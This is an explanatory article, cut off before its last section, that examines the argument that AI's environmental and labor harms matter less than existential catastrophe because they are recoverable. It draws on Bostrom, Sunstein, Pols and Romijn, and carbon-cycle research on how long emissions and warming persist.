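# Reversibility as a reason to give AI's environmental and labor costs lower priority

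## What is the argument from reversibility, and who makes it?

The argument from reversibility is that preventing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization should take priority over reducing AI's environmental and labor harms, because the world can recover from those harms but not from extinction or permanent collapse. People who accept the argument grant that making and running AI systems warms the climate, depletes water supplies and injures some of the people who do the work. The argument is part of a long-running dispute between people who study AI's current effects on society and the environment and people who study whether much more capable systems could escape human control.

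*Production harm* means harm done in making and running AI systems (emissions, water use, pollution, injury to workers), as opposed to harm done by what the systems do. It comes from mining metals, making chips, building data centers, powering and cooling them, and disposing of worn-out machines. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, follows that life cycle from raw materials to disposal. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) distinguishes the environmental part of this harm from the environmental damage that comes from applying AI, for instance in the search for oil. Production harm has little to do with how capable a system is, since two models that draw the same power from the same coal plant emit the same amount even if one is much better than the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes energy-hungry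 data centers as a hazard "not tied to AI model capabilities."

AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk, cites an estimate in *What about the environmental impacts of AI* that data centers used 4% of US electricity in 2023 and caused 2% of US greenhouse gas emissions. Those figures cover all data centers, and AI was then a small part of what they did. The same page puts the water that data centers draw worldwide, including the water needed to generate their electricity, at about 500 billion liters, or 0.02% of all the fresh water people withdraw. A share that small can still strain local water supplies, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) raises the possibility that data centers will compete with farms for water in drought-prone countries. Data workers, the people who label, rate or filter material for AI systems, face a different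 kind of harm. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya were paid less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

The other side of the comparison is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity could lose that potential without going extinct, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one such case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a similar distinction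 for AI, separating extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment from "recoverable disruption or catastrophe". Some writers, including Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term mainly for extinction, because most debates about AI concern extinction.

Bostrom writes that even if a global nuclear war brought civilization down, one might expect people to rebuild it eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not rebuild.

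Cause prioritization compares such unlike things by ranking problems according to how much good an extra unit of effort (a dollar, a year of someone's career) would do on each. It is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. A serious problem can still rank low if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, perhaps because the problem is smaller than others, because many people already work on it, or because money does little to solve it. One example is *Climate change*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The profile concentrates on extinction because its writers think reducing existential threats should be among humanity's biggest priorities. It reports that most scientists consider it close to impossible for climate change to cause extinction directly, but adds that climate change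 poses grave dangers short of extinction and makes other threats worse.

### Endurable and terminal risks

In this literature, sorting disasters by whether people can recover from them goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six boxes, and he gives an example for each.

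| | Personal | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endurable** | theft of a car | recession in one country | thinning of the ozone layer |
| **Terminal** | fatal car crash | genocide | existential risk |

An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but the people it affects can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk kills them or harms them irreversibly, leaving them far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to.

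Bostrom classifies moderate global warming as "endurable", along with threats to biodiversity and major worldwide recessions, but he warns that an endurable risk can still be grave and unacceptable. He would also count a conventional world war, or ten years of rule by an empire like the Nazis', as endurable, because humanity could recover from either in time. He adds that such events could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups, so a harm's classification depends on whose recovery is being considered.

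The grid is of limited help in ranking AI's carbon emissions. The word "moderate" matters a lot, because the same paper lists runaway global warming as a possible cause of extinction, eleventh on a list that Bostrom ordered roughly by likelihood. He was also classifying warming as a whole, and a single industry's share of it raises different questions.

In 2013 he revised the grid. Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and scope extends to all future generations. An "endurable" harm is now one that is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life, and the definition no longer mentions recovery. The argument from reversibility therefore depends on the older grid, which ties a milder classification to the prospect of recovery.

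### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI's production harms are recoverable.
2. Existential catastrophe is not recoverable.
3. People should deal with irrecoverable harms before recoverable ones.
4. So production harms deserve lower priority than existential catastrophe.

A harm is "recoverable" here if whoever suffers it can again do about as well as before, even if things never return to how they were. No known text states all four steps, so the numbered version is reconstructed from the work of different writers, several of whom stop well short of its conclusion.

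Step 2 has the most support, because it is true by definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity would be unable to recover, and Bostrom and Ord both build permanence into the term. But it does not follow from the definition that AI is at all likely to cause such a disaster, or that anyone's efforts would make one less likely, and the argument depends on both of these unstated assumptions. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Someone with that view could accept steps 1 to 3 exactly as worded and still spend nothing on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

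The claim about production harms in step 1 has no obvious author. Bostrom's remark on moderate warming comes closest, but it predates today's AI industry. In a textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI's dangers by severity and call "catastrophic" those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but generally allow eventual recovery. Their examples are mass unemployment, cyberattacks and surveillance, which all come from what AI systems do. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by contrast, counts the energy used in training among the ways AI could help cause a climate catastrophe. It repeats an estimate from 2019 or earlier that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing.

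Grey and Segerie come close to step 3. They write that if advanced AI caused an existential catastrophe, humanity could not learn from the mistake and put better safeguards in place. Bostrom observed in 2002 that trial and error has shaped how people handle wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, but it is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to try again. Swoboda and colleagues likewise argue that if superintelligent AI poses existential risks, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. However, Grey and Segerie report that some researchers want to prevent unlikely, extreme events "alongside addressing current harms", which is a much weaker demand than preventing those events before addressing current harms.

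The comparison people quote most often for step 4 comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2023 called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Biased decisions are harm done by what AI systems do, so his remark doesn't cover emissions, water or data work. He also didn't base the comparison on whether people could recover from the harm, and he went on to say that people need to confront bias urgently.

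### The argument from size

Writers on the AI safety side who do play down environmental costs argue instead that the costs are small. *What about the environmental impacts of AI* estimates that a typical query to GPT-4 took about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, which corresponds to roughly 2 milliliters of water and 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. An average American who sent 10,000 extra queries a day would add about 5% to their carbon footprint and 2% to their water use. The page, which dates from early 2025, describes the worldwide impact as moderate but predicts that the totals will grow. It also notes that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use substantially more computing.

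Andy Masley, a blogger in the effective altruism movement who is himself worried about advanced AI, made the same kind of case in 2026. He compares the energy used by one prompt to that of ten Google searches, and thinks worrying about it is like stopping the microwave a few seconds early to help the climate. He has since extended the criticism to reporting on data centers, and considers most of that reporting badly misleading. He never argues that the damage matters less because the world will recover from it.

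One of these grounds for a low ranking can weaken without the other. If data centers' emissions tripled, the argument from smallness would weaken, but the argument from recovery would stand as long as the larger damage could still heal. A data worker who never recovers from what she read is one person among billions, so her injury barely affects a comparison of sizes, but it is a direct counterexample to step 1.

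Bostrom's own case for putting existential risk first is also mainly about size. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, lives in expectation. From calculations like this he derives a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as "an aid to prioritization" and says it isn't absolute, because there are other moral ends.

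Permanence matters in this calculation because a permanent collapse would mean the loss of nearly all of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives, while one that lasted a century would mean the loss of only a small fraction. The calculation also assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who rejects that assumption can reject the calculation and still believe that irreversible losses deserve special care, so the argument from reversibility does not depend entirely on maxipok.

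Not everybody agrees that the environmental costs are small. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which they could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Environmental harm was one of five risks that the panel gave a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, even if people took practical countermeasures. A catastrophic outcome meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The percentages are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world frequencies. They also concede that the different thresholds may not be equivalent, and $100 billion is surely easier to reach than a million deaths. Humanity could recover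 from either, though, so the 2002 grid would still class these outcomes as endurable. The survey is evidence against the claim that the environmental costs are small, but it does not affect step 1.

### Calls to step aside

If the argument from reversibility were widely used, AI safety researchers would presumably be telling people who work on emissions or labor conditions to make way. Häggström looked for such calls and found few. He places AI's energy consumption and carbon footprint within AI ethics, which mostly concerns present-day systems, and contrasts it with AI safety, which concentrates on existential risk. He had expected the two sides to accuse each other roughly equally, but found that calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. From the safety side he could cite little more than an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky,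 one of the field's founders, and Hinton's comparison. This is one scholar's impression from reading and conversation, not a systematic count, and he openly places most of his own work on the safety side. But *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) is consistent with his impression. Brauner and Chan had volunteered to help collect signatures for a public statement on extinction risk, and they wrote that people should talk about present harms too.

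Masley comes closest to an exception. He calls public attention a scarce resource and fears that voters will come to see a ban on new data centers as the toughest possible stance on AI. Politicians who backed a ban would then have satisfied the public's demand for action, and later proposals to regulate the most advanced models would seem unnecessary. If state-level bans do little for safety, he writes, they look like "a dangerous distraction". He says repeatedly that he is unsure of all this.

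Critics of AI safety have made the opposite complaint for years. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that once existential risk is considered, people can dismiss any merely present concern as unimportant by comparison. They want to draw attention back to concerns that include AI's energy use, its water use and the conditions of the workers who train it. They object to multiplying a small probability by a vast number of future lives, which they think leaves no room for human rights, so they too are mostly answering the argument from size. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) hold that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats. They discuss five present harms (bias, false output, the displacement of creative work,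 misinformation and loss of privacy), none of which is a production harm, and mention AI's carbon footprint only once. They expect their opponents to answer with a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which calls even the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom was writing about world wars and plagues, and about humankind as a whole, and he acknowledged how tragic these disasters were for the people they struck.

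The usual reply is that attention is not a fixed pool. Häggström imagines two neighboring fields that draw on the same supply of interest and money. If the supply is constant, one field's gain is the other's loss, but a surge of interest in one may enlarge the supply and benefit both. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm to society, or a benefit. They worried much more about the immediate harms than about the existential ones, and reading about catastrophic risk did not reduce that concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes cautiously said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense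 of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured what people thought after reading headlines, not how foundations and legislatures spend money. Swoboda and colleagues judge the complaint about distraction to be largely unsupported but allow that some trade-offs remain. A foundation with one grant left does have a fixed pool and must choose between applicants.

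## What makes a harm recoverable, and for whom?

A foundation that gave low priority to harms that heal would first have to decide what counts as healing. Sometimes the earlier state comes back, as when a flooded field drains, and then the harm was *reversible*. Sometimes it doesn't come back, but whoever suffered the harm ends up doing about as well as before, which makes the harm *recoverable*. And sometimes neither happens, and the victim gets something of value in place of what was lost, usually money. That is *compensation*. These outcomes can come apart:

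| Case | Does the earlier state return? | Does the one harmed do about as well again? | Who can receive compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polluted river that people later clean | Mostly | Yes, if still there to use it | People who lost income or health |
| A lost leg and a good prosthesis | No | Often | The person who lost the leg |
| An extinct species | No | Not the species, though people may replace what it did for them | People who depended on it |
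| A dead worker whose employer pays the family | No | No | The family |

A polluted river is an easy case for someone who only wants to fish in it, but people may also value a river for its origins and history. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin for the example of a wild river that engineers restore as an artificial watercourse. Goodin considers this an inadequate substitute, however clean the water. And if the fish take twenty years to return, a family that sold its boat in the second year doesn't get its living back, because a cleanup does nothing about the years when the river was dirty.

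In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), Goodin distinguished compensation that replaces a person's means to the ends she already had from compensation that helps her pursue different ends. A prosthesis doesn't restore a hiker's lost leg, but it does much of what the leg did, so she can go on hiking. A cash award that pays for a piano and years of lessons gives her something else to enjoy. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, make a similar point with an example from Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001), in which a loaf of bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is not a substitute for it.

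The hiker who became a pianist may have recovered if welfare means overall satisfaction with life, but not if it means being able to do what she cared about. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows that a loss may be irreparable even when people can do something about it, because what they can do is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. This makes it hard to sort other people's injuries into recoverable and irrecoverable ones.

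Whether an extinction is recoverable depends on what people valued about the species. Pols and Romijn imagine that the Javan rhinoceros dies out and another large herbivore fills its place in the ecosystem. The new herbivore is a replacement for someone who cared only about grazing, but not for someone who cared about the rhinoceros itself. Sunstein calls the second kind of loss incommensurable, meaning that people don't value the thing in the way they value money. He adds that this doesn't make it infinitely valuable, since people will give up only so much to save a species or keep a friend.

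A payment to a dead worker's family compensates the family for its own loss, but the worker gets nothing from it. Treating repair and compensation as one thing can hide this difference. Khan and Prithula (2026) do this in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* when they write that irreversibility "removes the possibility of repair or compensation." They rank eleven categories of harm from most to least irreversible. Environmental and ecological harm comes first, physical or medical harm third, psychological harm fourth, and financial or occupational harm last because, they argue, restitution, new jobs, insurance and welfare payments can make up for most of it.

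The ranking is weak evidence for or against step 1 of the argument from reversibility, the claim that AI's production harms are recoverable, because Khan and Prithula support each rank with only a few words of description and no measurements. The ranking appears to count against step 1, but they file carbon emissions and electronic waste under "digital and technological harm", which ranks only seventh, and their description for that rank is about restoring data from backups and patching software.

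### The triviality problem

In one sense every event is irreversible, because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, Sunstein writes, the afternoon is gone forever. A government can tear up a highway it built in May, but it can't go back and use the land differently that month. Pols and Romijn point out that one could also argue that nothing is irreversible, since people could in principle undo the effects of any change given enough time, energy and resources. If every harm is irreversible, or none is, reversibility gives no reason to treat one harm as a lower priority than another. In *Irreversible Loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) proposes a narrower notion of irreversibility to answer the objection that the notion is therefore empty.

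Several disciplines use the word "irreversible" in different senses. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. In thermodynamics the word implies no blame, since no real process is completely reversible. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that neither healing nor treatment will restore the function. An economist may mean a sunk cost, such as money that a firm has spent on advertising. Sunstein notes that even spending on office equipment is partly irreversible in this sense, because the equipment resells for less than it cost. A data center could likewise be an irreversible investment without having harmed anyone.

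Sunstein thinks environmentalists who call a harm irreversible are best understood as meaning one of two things. One is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, which he finds fits climate change best. The other is the loss of something qualitatively unique, which fits the extinction of species. Both are narrower than "gone forever", and neither depends on whether any particular victim recovers. He also warns against reading too much into permanence alone, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but nobody thinks it calls for special precautions.

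Calling a harm reversible or irreversible is trivial unless the writer specifies which features of the earlier state must return and by when, and few writers do. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles in which one or both terms played a substantive part, and found that 74.7% defined neither. Some authors used "irreversible" relative to human timescales, so the change might still reverse over a longer period. Others used it categorically, for changes that nothing could ever reverse. Extinction is the obvious categorical case. Buhr and colleagues also list heavy water pollution, but that label seems too strong for any river that people could dredge.

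Published definitions don't agree either. Buhr and colleagues quote two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". An oil slick that spread in a day and took ten years to break down would be irreversible by the older definition, but not by the newer one if the period of interest is a century. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so a polluted riverbed that would never recover naturally would count as irreversibly polluted even if a crew with dredgers could clear it in one summer. The IPCC wrote these definitions for the climate, not for rivers, but people often borrow the word without its definition.

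Pols and Romijn offer a definition that avoids both kinds of triviality. A change is irreversible *for a party X* if it meets three conditions:

1. X can expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
2. X lacks the capacities and resources to undo them, and cannot acquire them.
3. The effects include the loss of something that X has reason to think nothing can replace, or the creation of something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

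If Jones plays tennis instead of working one afternoon, the loss is recoverable because he can work just as well on another afternoon. The extinction of the rhinoceros is an irrecoverable loss for someone who valued the species itself.

Pols and Romijn find similar conditions in earlier work, including Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013): a long duration, a high cost of revoking the change, and the lack of a substitute. They object that Verbruggen looks only at how well a system functions, and so risks missing losses such as the destruction of a holy place. Revocability also differs from reversibility, because revoking a decision may not undo its effects. For example, a council can revoke a permit to drain a marsh after the marsh is already dry.

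The phrase "has reason to" leaves much room for dispute about what is replaceable. Pols and Romijn accept a broad definition because they want it to flag changes that need a closer look, and they don't claim that every irreversible harm is forbidden. A change can be both irreversible and good, as education usually is.

### Possible, affordable, likely and in time

People who agree on a standard may still mean different things when they say that someone can undo a harm. Suppose a chip factory has left solvents in a riverbed above a small town. Cleaning the river is *physically possible* if the equipment exists, *affordable* if somebody who could reasonably be expected to pay has the money, and *likely* if they will probably pay. It happens *in time* if the people whom the solvents harmed still live there and can benefit. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for a weaker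 claim doesn't establish a stronger one, so a successful test of a dredger doesn't show that the town can afford to use it.

Environmental scientists have found the same gaps. One definition that Buhr and colleagues collected includes a warning that changes reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice. They also quote two ecologists who observe that reversibility often depends on costs and public support. Sunstein describes reversibility as a continuum. Lost forests can grow back and developed land can return to its original state, so the useful question is often how much restoration would cost. Restoration is sometimes prohibitively expensive or impossible at any price.

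People also disagree about how long a recovery can take and still count as one. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Someone who takes a long enough view can call almost any physical change reversible. Ice sheets, for example, may grow back on geological timescales, but any species that died out in the meantime will not return. Buhr and colleagues therefore want researchers to state both the timescale and whose interests it reflects.

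The contrast with existential catastrophe is sharpest if "recoverable" means only that recovery is physically possible, because after extinction nobody is left to recover. But if people could clean the river and never do, the solvents harm the town just as much as they would if cleaning it were impossible. To justify giving a harm lower priority, defenders of step 1 would therefore have to show at least that recovery is likely.

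Giving a harm lower priority because it is reversible could make it less likely to be reversed. Rivers rarely get cleaned unless somebody campaigns, sues or pays, and the argument is for putting less effort into harms of this kind. A defender can reply that these harms would still get some attention, or that somebody else will do the work later. Sunstein reports a similar general argument for delay, that later generations will almost certainly be richer and know more, so they will be better placed to deal with environmental problems. That makes an eventual cleanup more affordable, but the cleanup would still come too late for the people who drank the water.

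The defender should apply the same standard of recoverability to both sides of the comparison. Not every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Bostrom's 2002 term "crunch" describes a permanent loss of potential that leaves people alive, and the survivors might have the physical means to rebuild but never manage it. If that makes a crunch irrecoverable, a river that nobody will ever clean is irrecoverable too. If the river counts as recoverable because cleaning it is physically possible, some crunches are recoverable for the same reason. Extinction is irrecoverable by any standard, so the defender's contrast is safest when the feared catastrophe is extinction.

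### Whose recovery?

The party X in Pols and Romijn's definition can be anyone from a single person to the whole of humanity, and the same change can be irreversible for one and reversible for another. They give the example of Tanzania, where the government granted foreign investors 99-year leases on land, some of it for growing biofuel crops. A smallholder who used to farm the land will not outlive such a lease, though the country may. Similarly, a government can repeal an unjust law, but the minority that suffers under it usually can't.

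Pols and Romijn call a change *locally irreversible* if some group cannot undo it but humanity as a whole could, and *universally irreversible* if even humanity as a whole could not. Large-scale deforestation is locally irreversible, because an international effort could address damage that the local community cannot. The melting of the Greenland ice sheet is universally irreversible, and so is the death of a language's last speaker. The terms describe who could undo a change, not how many people it hurts, so the death of one worker is also universally irreversible.

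Whether a harm counts as endurable or terminal in Bostrom's grid of risks depends on whether we consider a worker, a town or the species. For one person, Bostrom counts death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal. A psychological injury that kept a worker from working or living with her family for the rest of her life would arguably be terminal too. If a town loses its wells, the harm is endurable as long as the town can pipe in water from elsewhere, and terminal if everyone has to leave. For humanity, both the worker's injury and the town's loss are endurable and nearly imperceptible.

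Bostrom accepts that the verdicts can differ in this way, and not only for conventional war and persecution. He writes that a limited nuclear exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential risk but might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targets.

A town's fate can also differ from its residents'. They may prosper elsewhere after the town has disappeared. Or newcomers may fill the houses and tax receipts may recover, while the former residents never regain what they lost. The town recovers in the second case because a group can replace its members. Humanity has recovered from the Second World War in this sense, since the world's population is now several times larger than it was before the war, but that growth does nothing for the people who died.

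A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that humanity's priorities should depend on what affects humanity as a whole. Bostrom writes that past wars and epidemics haven't significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or settled the long-term fate of the species. An organization that acts on behalf of everyone, including people not yet born, has reason to care most about events that would do either. The injured worker can turn to institutions such as courts, unions and health services, which deal with harm to particular people.

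The defender can also reply that the triviality problem returns when harms are judged person by person. Building roads, growing food and running hospitals all kill some people who would otherwise have lived. If one victim who never recovers made a harm irrecoverable, almost every large human activity would cause irrecoverable harm, and the label would be useless for ranking. Human extinction would also be terminal for every person alive, so counting people one at a time doesn't favor the worker's claim over theirs.

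Critics object that harm falls on individual people rather than on humanity as a whole, which has no experiences apart from those of its members. When someone says that humanity will recover from an industrial disaster, they mean that other people will later be doing well, which does not benefit the dead. Paying a dead worker's family comes closer to recovery, because the family also lost something. On this view, "recoverable" gives false comfort because it suggests that the victims will be all right when the claim is about other people.

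This objection doesn't show that production harms are as bad as extinction. The defender can still argue that extinction is a larger harm, but that argument would be just as good if no injured worker ever recovered. For recoverability to strengthen the case, the defender has to show either that the victims themselves usually recover, or that the group's survival matters for some reason beyond its members' welfare. Some people believe the latter. Pols and Romijn cite the environmental philosopher Bryan Norton, who argues that the goal should be the long-term survival of cultural communities rather than of humans as such. Someone who agreed with Norton would have a reason to take the loss of a small community very seriously, even if all its members lived on elsewhere.

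Setting priorities for humanity as a whole also doesn't settle who owes what to whom. In *Responsibility, care and repair in/of AI*, the geographer Jessica McLean (2024) criticizes a public statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. She sees it as evidence that the people who profit from digital technologies take too little responsibility for the environmental and social harms these already cause, and she wants care and repair to come first. A company that has injured a worker presumably owes her something however well humanity is doing, and donating to research on extinction would not meet that obligation. A foundation that injured nobody might reasonably rank existing harms and extinction risk differently than the company should.

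## Can AI's carbon emissions be undone?

AI's carbon emissions can be only partly undone. Forests and machines can take carbon dioxide out of the air, and if they removed as much as AI's data centers had put in, the warming from those emissions would gradually fade. Natural processes alone would need many thousands of years to do the same. But removal would do little about sea level for centuries, and it could not help people who had already died from the extra heat.

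AI's share of the world's emissions is still small, but that supports only the argument from size. For carbon emissions, step 1 of the argument from reversibility depends on what happens to the carbon dioxide after it leaves the power plant.

### What happens to a tonne of carbon dioxide

Most methane breaks down in the air within a few decades. Carbon dioxide instead moves between the air, the ocean and the land, and leaves that system only when its carbon ends up in rock.

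Suppose a coal plant emits a tonne of carbon dioxide while powering a data center. Over the next few decades plants and soils take up some of it, because plants tend to grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and the surface of the sea dissolves some more. Over centuries, currents carry the dissolved carbon into the deep ocean, which makes room for more at the surface. Seawater can hold a great deal because the gas reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate:

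CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O ⇌ 2 HCO₃⁻

The reaction uses up carbonate, so the more carbon dioxide the sea has already absorbed, the less it can take of the next tonne.

To measure how fast all this happens, Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, compared fifteen models of the carbon cycle and climate. In each one they added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air at once and watched it disappear. That is 367 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about nine years of the world's current emissions. They then fitted a curve to the average of the models. It gives the fraction of the added gas that is still in the air after *t* years, and climate scientists call it an impulse response function:

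*f*(*t*) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 *e*<sup>−*t*/394.4</sup> + 0.2824 *e*<sup>−*t*/36.54</sup> + 0.2763 *e*<sup>−*t*/4.304</sup>

At the start, the four numbers add up to 1, so all the gas is in the air. The first term stays constant, the second shrinks within centuries, the third within decades and the last within a few years. The terms are chosen to make the curve fit, and don't each stand for a separate natural process.

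The fitted curve puts 41% of the gas still in the air after 100 years. The constant contributes 0.217, the second term 0.174 and the third 0.018, while the last term is effectively zero. After 1,000 years, 23.5% remains, from the constant and 0.018 from the second term. The models the curve was fitted to averaged 25% at that point, give or take 9 percentage points.

| Years after the emission | Still in the air | In the ocean | On land | Warming from the whole pulse | Sea-level rise from warmer water alone |
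|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 19% | 0.19°C | 0.9 cm |
| 100 | 41% | 33% | 23% | 0.18°C | 1.8 cm |
| 1,000 | 23.5% | 59% | 16% | 0.14°C | 4.6 cm |

(The percentages don't quite add up to 100 because they mix averages with values from the curve.)

One tonne is much less than 367 billion. Joos and colleagues found that smaller pulses leave the air somewhat faster, but that pulse size has less effect on the warming per tonne.

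The formula's curve covers only the first thousand years, so its constant doesn't mean that a fifth of the gas stays in the air forever. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) describes two slower stages that follow. First, calcium carbonate, the material of chalk and seashells, dissolves on the sea floor and on land. This neutralizes some of the acidity and lets the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide, over roughly 3,000 to 7,000 years. Then silicate rocks weather, and their calcium locks the remaining carbon into new carbonate sediment over hundreds of thousands of years. A large natural release of carbon warmed the planet about 55 million years ago, and sediment cores show that the recovery took around 150,000 years.

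The share of carbon that stays in the air also depends on how much people emit in total. In the models that Archer and colleagues compared, about 20% of a pulse of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after the ocean had absorbed what it could. For a pulse five times as large, which would mean burning nearly all the world's fossil fuel, the figure was about 35%.

This is hard to reconcile with the common belief that carbon dioxide lasts about a century. Archer and colleagues attribute that belief to confusion between two meanings of "lifetime". A particular molecule may stay in the air for only a few years before the sea absorbs it, but the sea often releases another in exchange, which leaves the concentration unchanged. The effect on the climate depends on how long the concentration takes to come back down. Archer and colleagues also criticize a shortcut that divides the extra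 carbon in the air by the amount that land and sea currently absorb each year. This gives a lifetime of 50 to 100 years, but only the first part of the gas leaves at close to that rate.

### Why temperatures stay up

The concentration of carbon dioxide starts to fall once emissions stop, but the planet barely cools. While carbon dioxide is building up, the deep ocean has not yet fully warmed, so it draws heat down from the surface and keeps the air cooler than it would otherwise be. After emissions stop, the falling concentration traps less heat, which cools the surface, but the ocean also continues to warm and draws down less heat, which warms the surface. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, explain that the two effects nearly cancel because both depend on how quickly the deep ocean mixes.

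In one model, emissions grew by 2% a year until the carbon dioxide concentration reached a chosen peak, then stopped overnight. For peaks between 450 and 1,200 parts per million, the average temperature stayed within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped until the year 3000. The warming from any one emission also arrives quickly. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, estimated a median delay of 10.1 years between an emission and its peak warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. So a tonne emitted in 2026 will probably cause close to its full warming by the late 2030s, and most of that warming will probably last for a thousand years.

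If people stop emitting carbon, the temperature roughly stops rising, but it doesn't go back down by itself. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, was a response to some readers who took the news that climate change is irreversible to mean that nothing could be done about it.

Changes in rainfall would last as long as the warming. Solomon and colleagues estimated that a carbon dioxide peak of about 450 parts per million would permanently cut dry-season rainfall by 8–10% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. For comparison, rainfall in the American "dust bowl" fell by about 10% for a decade or two.

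Sea level rise is harder to undo, because it continues after the temperature has leveled off. Heat keeps spreading into the deep ocean and expanding the water, and ice sheets keep melting. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC expects seas to rise by about 2 to 3 meters over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 meters at 2°C, and 19 to 22 meters at 5°C. It has low confidence in these numbers, but high confidence that seas will stay elevated for thousands of years.

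Solomon and colleagues called a change irreversible if it lasted beyond the year 3000, and they expressly left out the possibility that people might remove carbon dioxide from the air. Like the IPCC's definitions of irreversibility, theirs covers only natural recovery. Their result rules out the climate recovering on its own, but it doesn't rule out people reversing the change by removing the gas.

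### How much data centers emit

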